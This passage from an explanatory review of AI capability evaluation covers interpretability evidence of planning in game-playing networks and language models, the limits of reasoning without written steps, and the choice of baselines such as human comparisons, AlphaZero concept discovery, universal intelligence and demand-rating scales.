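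Erasing what the 59 plan grids had stored from earlier steps lowered the success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 grids. Erasing 37 randomly chosen plan grids still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of grids doesn't explain the difference. The researchers also used their account to improve the network. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after they strengthened the extension step by a factor of 1.4. This is only one level, but a wrong account of the method would probably not have led to a change that worked.

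Reading the plan grids directly also showed that the earlier probe for the agent's direction was partly at fault, because it had given weight to activity that merely accompanied the plan. Interventions on the grids redirected the agent 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for interventions using the probe.

The 2024 study tentatively concluded that the network does not compare alternative plans, because the researchers found no stored value for each plan. In the later study, routes compete in a way that comes close to such a comparison, with the strength of the marks acting as a rough value.

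The main mechanisms also appeared in four other networks with the same design, which the researchers trained from different random starting points. There is less evidence for other designs. In a ResNet, the 2024 study confirmed only that the network holds a plan and that interventions can change it. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a ResNet, and in a DRC network that plays a simplified Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

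### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine similar to AlphaZero. It normally uses a neural network to guide a search through possible sequences of moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network rates every legal move in a position in a single pass, yet it reaches a rating above 2600 on Lichess. The researchers wanted to know whether it looks ahead within that pass.

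"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version does not, because simple rules of thumb might be enough to solve easier ones. In one puzzle, White wins by moving a knight to g6, where a pawn has to capture it, and then checkmating with a rook on h4. If the network looks ahead, its internal activity for the h4 square should affect its choice of the knight move, even though no piece moves to h4 until White's next move.

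To test this, the researchers made a small change to each position that strongly affected the network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied the activity on one square from the changed position into the original. Copying it on the square of the player's second move (h4 in the example) typically had an effect equivalent to lowering the chance of the right first move from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the other squares, excluding the changed square and the square of the first move, typically had an effect equivalent to lowering it from 50% to 37%.

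A probe could also identify the player's second move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe was not computing the moves by itself. Jenner and colleagues have both predictive and causal evidence of look-ahead. But they selected difficult puzzles that the network solves and studied only one line of play in each. Their results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions or whether it compares alternatives.

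*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) filled part of this gap. In puzzles with an alternative line, disrupting the squares involved in one line often led the network to choose the other. Cruz also found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, though the probe's accuracy at that distance was low. The mechanism varied with the position. One component that Jenner and colleagues had identified mattered most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, as in the knight example, and much less in other positions.

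Even when the network looks ahead correctly, it may play the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an earlier layer favored the winning move but the final output was wrong. The tests from the 2024 study gave similar signs of look-ahead on these puzzles. In 63.4% of them, the right move still ranked first just before the last stage of the final layer, which makes it less likely that one of the many layers had simply hit on it by luck.

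Most of these puzzles require a sacrifice, but the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe play. When they changed the network's activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. This is good evidence that the preference contributes to the errors, but the figure probably overstates how many solutions the preference had suppressed. With the same change, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in a more general set that no layer had solved before, perhaps because chess puzzles tend to reward aggressive play.

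From the final moves alone, a tester would have concluded that the network had missed these wins, but the evidence of look-ahead inside the network would have suggested that it would play them. Testers need both kinds of evidence to find the source of such a failure.

### Language models without written reasoning

Researchers can use similar methods to study what a language model works out before it writes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, activity representing "rabbit" was already present at the break between the lines. Changing such activity changed both the rhyme and the words leading up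 to it.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that a model plans only if it holds a representation of a later word that both causes it to write that word and shapes the words before it. Predicting later outputs with a probe isn't enough to show planning, because a probe could also do this for a program that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which doesn't plan.

Their tests on Alibaba's Qwen-3 models show that the result from Claude may not hold for other models. The larger models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme in advance, but they seldom shaped the line to lead up to it. They did better over shorter distances. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" before "accountant". In the 14-billion-parameter model, activity representing "accountant" helped to produce "an". *What's the Plan?* reports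 that interventions can change the rhyme in many models, so at least the ability to identify a rhyme in advance seems common.

But choosing a rhyme takes little planning. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how many steps models can work through without writing them down. The model receives the links of a network in which several equally long branches start from one point, and it has to name the first stop on the branch that leads to a given endpoint. Suppose the links are S–A, E–H, S–B, A–D, C–F, B–E, S–C, D–G and F–I, and the goal is to get from S to H. Tracing back from H leads to E, then B, then S, so the answer is B. Since the branches look alike from S, a model that doesn't trace the connection can only guess.

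The researchers made the branches longer until the models did no better than chance:

| Model | Most steps without written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Small network trained only on this task | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, after training on the task | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

These figures are generous because a model needed to beat chance reliably at only one number of branches. Models that could write out their reasoning solved 20-step problems, the longest tested, after very little training. The great majority of the planning in GPT-5's valid 1,729-step plan may therefore have depended on its reasoning tokens, but results from a different task can't establish that.

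Seven steps is not a fixed limit on silent planning. Models trained only on problems with six, seven or eight steps never beat chance, but models trained on five-step problems could then handle up to eight. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small networks learned to handle at least 15 steps because they trained on short problems as well as long ones. The main difficulty seems to be discovering the method when training rewards only a correct final answer. GPT-5.4 is also no longer among the strongest models, and the researchers could not train it on the task, so its score is a lower bound.

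For other planning tasks, testers can run the same problems with written reasoning on and off. If the score drops sharply without it, most of the planning probably happens in text that people can read. If the score stays about the same, testers need probes and interventions to find out how the model chose its actions.

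## Choosing a standard for abilities unlike human ones

Most tests compare AI systems with people. Readers know roughly what people can do, so the result is easy to understand. But this comparison can lead testers to conclude that a system lacks an ability because it failed for an irrelevant reason, or because it succeeded by a method that people don't use. And if people can solve every task in a test, the test can't show what a system can do that people can't.

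### Failing for an irrelevant reason

Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that objects fall. But when psychologists show them an object floating in the air, they stare at it longer than at an object on a support, which suggests that they do expect things to fall. They drop toys because they can't control their hands well. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses this case to argue that a machine's failures may also hide what it knows. He recommends three ways to make comparisons fairer:

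- **Limit the machine like a person.** Changes too small for people to see can make an image-recognition network mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of the networks, the changes needed to fool them became visible, and people who saw the images briefly made the same mistake.
- **Limit people like the machine.** Some networks label meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from the same labels agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.
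- **Give each a suitable version of the task.** Psychologists who study how animals and people learn from rewards give rats water and adults money, because dollars would not motivate a rat.

The same problem affects tests of language models. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a study in which people beat models at matching verbs to their subjects in long, nested sentences. The people had been given instructions, practice and feedback, but the models had been given none. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

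Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that a failure always shows a missing ability. Besides unequal instructions, they list too little computation and interference inside the system as reasons a system can fail at a task despite having the ability. For example, a network may have learned a general method of addition while memorised answers still override it.

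Testers can't always tell whether a difficulty is irrelevant to the ability being tested. In one kind of puzzle, ABC becomes ABE and the solver has to change MNO in the same way, to MNQ. Language models matched or beat the average person at such puzzles, but their scores fell when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Critics concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, which the models did badly without running code. If a tester printed each letter's position next to it and the scores recovered, that would show that counting was the obstacle.

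Testers could use this kind of argument to excuse any failure, so they need to remove the suspected obstacle and test again. Firestone gives two cases in which the failure remained. First, to test whether chimpanzees lacked only the vocal tract for speech, researchers raised one among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Second, nine image-recognition networks did little or no better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. Firestone could not attribute this failure to eyesight or a restricted choice of labels. Those networks are old, so the result is weak evidence about current systems, but it shows that a fair comparison can confirm a difference.

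Comparisons can also be unfair because testers overestimate people. Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation" in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of expecting near-perfect accuracy from a model while dismissing people's mistakes as slips. Testers can avoid this by giving people the same problems. In the small Blocksworld problems described earlier, 39 of 50 people succeeded, so a model that solves 80% of them is not below human level.

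### Succeeding by an unhuman method

In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver, who worked on the program, describing the 37th move of the second game. Players learn to make that kind of move only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. People watching thought the operator might have misplaced the stone. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and Go players now consider it reasonable.

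A test that scored AlphaGo by its agreement with experts would have counted this move as an error. The same test would have marked down AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, as it improved. While learning from games against itself, AlphaGo Zero discovered the standard corner sequences that people play, then dropped some of them in favor of its own. Top players have since adopted some of its sequences. When the rules determine the winner, testers should therefore score results rather than resemblance to expert play.

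Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the error of treating any difference from the human method as proof that a system lacks an ability. In their example of addition, a system that has memorised a huge table of sums can't add, because it fails on any sum that isn't in the table. A system that has learned a general method can add, even if people use a different method. A tester can tell the two systems apart without knowing how people add, by setting sums that the table is unlikely to contain.

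One objection is that people are the right standard, because human thinking is the only undisputed example of thinking with language and language models learn from human writing. Millière and Rathkopf accept people as a starting point but not as a definition. If the definition of planning included how human brains do it, no computer could plan, whatever it achieved, and there would be nothing to test.

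This reply is convincing about whether a system has an ability, but the method still matters for predicting where the system will fail. A person who can solve college-level mathematics problems can also add a row of ones. Firestone notes that some machines of the time could solve such problems but failed at the addition. Testers who know that a system uses an unfamiliar method should check easy cases as well as hard ones.

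### What AlphaZero knows that people don't

On tests such as ARC-AGI-3, a system slightly better than people and one far better can both get full marks. To measure the difference, testers need tasks that people fail but with answers people can still check, such as very long plans or contests that people lose.

A contest shows how much stronger a system is but not why. The system might know something that people don't, or it might calculate more. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became superhuman at chess by playing itself, without training on human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that its network still represents many human chess concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that are absent from human games.

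They began with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two late versions of the program disagreed about the best move. One was 75 Elo points stronger, enough to take about 61% of the points against the other. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that it considered and rejected. They then looked for a set of weights that satisfied this condition at every step:

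sum of (weight × activity in the preferred line) ≥ sum of (weight × activity in a rejected line)

The activity means the numbers inside the network, as in the probes in the previous section. If the preferred line gives activity of 3 and 1 and the rejected line gives 1 and 2, weights of 1 and 0 satisfy the condition, because the weighted sums are 3 for the preferred line and 1 for the rejected line. The researchers kept the total size of the weights as small as possible, which removes irrelevant ones. They reversed the condition for concepts that AlphaZero tries to avoid, such as losing a piece. Each set of weights is a candidate concept.

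The study's 2023 preprint tested a similar method on known concepts. On new positions, the condition held 95% to 99% of the time for concepts describing which pieces are on the board, and 73% to 77% of the time for concepts taken from the chess engine Stockfish. Random weights would satisfy it about half the time.

Most candidates were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them in two ways:

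1. **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. It improved more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
2. **Novelty.** They ran 17,184 positions from human games and the same number from AlphaZero's games through the network. They kept a concept only if patterns of activity from AlphaZero's games could reproduce its weights more accurately than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

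Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both filters. The teachability result is good evidence that these concepts are useful, because it includes a comparison with ordinary training. The novelty result is weaker evidence, because the candidates came from AlphaZero's games and we would expect them to fit those games better than human games. Some players can also know a concept that is missing from the sample of human games.

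In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance left Black's king exposed, which made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen several moves later. AlphaZero used the familiar idea of provoking a weakness for an unfamiliar purpose, to prepare a long-term queen sacrifice.

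Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn the concepts. Each attempted puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
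| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

If the two sets of puzzles were equally hard, a difference this large would arise by luck only about 2% of the time. Schut and colleagues make the result look more certain by reporting an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But they also report that scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, which implies a standard error of at least 0.3.

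The grandmasters probably improved, but it is less clear that they learned the specific concepts. Seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions may have taught them to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it less likely for players who routinely look for such moves. The researchers could test it by showing some grandmasters solutions based on unrelated concepts, as they did with the student network.

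This method can measure knowledge that people don't already have, but the grandmasters can confirm only what people can learn. Testing with a student network instead of human students avoids that limit.

### A definition that does not mention people

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a standard that applies to any system that acts. It averages the system's success over every environment that a computer could simulate, giving simple environments more weight:

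Υ(π) = sum over all μ in E of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- **π** is the agent, meaning a rule that chooses each action from everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. It could be a maze, a game or a delivery problem.
- **E** is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
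- **K(μ)** is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.
- **Υ(π)** is the agent's universal intelligence.

Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because there is no general way to calculate K. A tester who finds a 500-bit program for an environment knows that K is at most 500. To show that K is exactly 500, the tester would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those programs run for a very long time, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all the programs that will never finish.

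The score also depends on the reference machine, which is the computer or programming language used to measure the programs. A language with a built-in command for mazes can describe a maze in very few bits. Suppose that there are only two environments and that agent A is good at mazes, while agent B is good at betting:

| | Maze | Betting game | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward for A | 0.9 | 0.2 | | |
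| Expected reward for B | 0.5 | 0.9 | | |
| Program length on machine 1 | 3 bits | 6 bits | 0.116 | 0.077 |
| Program length on machine 2 | 6 bits | 3 bits | 0.039 | 0.120 |

On machine 1, A scores 0.9/8 + 0.2/64 = 0.116, which is higher than B's score. On machine 2, B scores higher, although neither agent has changed. Any two machines' values of K differ by at most the length of a program that translates between them, but even a 100-bit translator could change an environment's weight by a factor of 10³⁰. Like bits of optimisation, the score needs no human baseline but depends on a choice by the tester, in this case the choice of machine.

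Universal intelligence also rewards breadth. If the shortest program that simulates chess is 1,000 bits long, even perfect play adds at most 2^(−1,000) to the score, so a superhuman chess engine could score almost nothing. This makes the score a poor measure of planning in specialised systems, though it may be reasonable for a definition of general intelligence.

In a shorter paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter suggest that more easily calculated measures of complexity should lead to practical tests. A tester could generate random short programs, discard those that run too long and average an agent's rewards on the rest. The result would still depend on the programming language, but testers could at least report which language they used and try several others.

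### Rating tasks by their demands

A more practical approach is to rate how demanding each task is and find the level at which a system starts to fail. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) uses 18 scales. Eleven cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover other sources of difficulty, namely how unusual a question is and how long it takes.

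Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more, with a written description and three examples for each level. GPT-4o used these to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its agreement with five human raters averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success, based on questions that are no more demanding in any other way. The study's 2025 preprint gives Llama-3.1-405B an ability of 4.3 in natural science, where it answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If a tester added hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. Other models' scores don't affect its ability either.

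The scales can also explain results that seem to conflict. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on one benchmark and 13.3% on another, though both supposedly test mathematical reasoning. The model's abilities in three kinds of reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5, far above the levels of 0 to 2 that a typical question on the first benchmark demands. A typical question on the second demands about 4 and sometimes 5, which is close to or above the model's abilities.

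Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the ratings could predict which questions a model would answer correctly. They trained a small statistical program on each model's results, using the 18 ratings and an estimate of how hard each question was to guess. They compared it with a language model trained to predict success from the question's text and with a simpler method based on the words in the question. The table covers pairs of questions in which the model answered one correctly and the other wrongly. It shows how often each method gave the correctly answered question the higher chance of success, where guessing would score 50%.

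| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Trained language model | Words in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 83.9% | 84.0% | 80.5% |
| Tasks left out of the training | 81.0% | 78.8% | 74.0% |
| Benchmarks left out of the training | 74.7% | 69.2% | 48.0% |

The ratings had no advantage on familiar tasks but predicted performance better on unfamiliar ones, where testers most need predictions. This is good evidence that the ratings capture something general about difficulty. The predictions were less reliable for OpenAI's o1, which had the highest accuracy of the 15 models (71.0% on new benchmarks). Few questions were hard enough to show where it would fail, and current models are much stronger.

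Demand scales don't require people to take the test, but they still depend on human ideas. People wrote their descriptions, and one scale measures the time a competent person would need. The rater also has to understand a task to judge its demands, so GPT-4o could hardly have rated AlphaZero's chess puzzles.

None of the 18 scales measures planning, and the study covers only text questions for language models. A program, instead of a rater, could set the levels of a planning scale using features such as the length of the shortest plan and how often one goal interferes with another. Testers could then rate the ability of planning programs, chess engines and language models on the same scale. To check the scale, they would have to predict results in domains they had not used to build it, as Zhou and colleagues did with new benchmarks.

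### When each comparison helps

Until such a scale exists, testers have to choose among ordinary baselines. Using two or more can reveal a misleading one.

| Standard | Informative when | Misleading when |
|---|---|---|
| People | The system will work with, replace or compete against people like those tested | People had better instructions or more memory, only the successful ones count, or the task is beyond everyone |
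| A solver | The question is whether a specialised program would do the job better | The solver is outdated or has too little time |
| The exact optimum | The problem is small enough to solve, and the tester wants to know how much room for improvement remains | Results on small problems don't carry over to large ones, or equilibrium play wins less than exploiting the actual opponents would |
| Random play | The tester needs to rule out luck | Readers take beating it as a sign of skill, or opponents lose to it through illegal moves |
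| Other models | The tester has to choose between models, or no person or solver is strong enough to compare | All the models are weak, all improve together, or one very weak model inflates the others' results |
| The best known result | Many strong contestants have tried the problem and nobody knows the optimum | Few have tried it, or a new record lowers the score of an unchanged answer |
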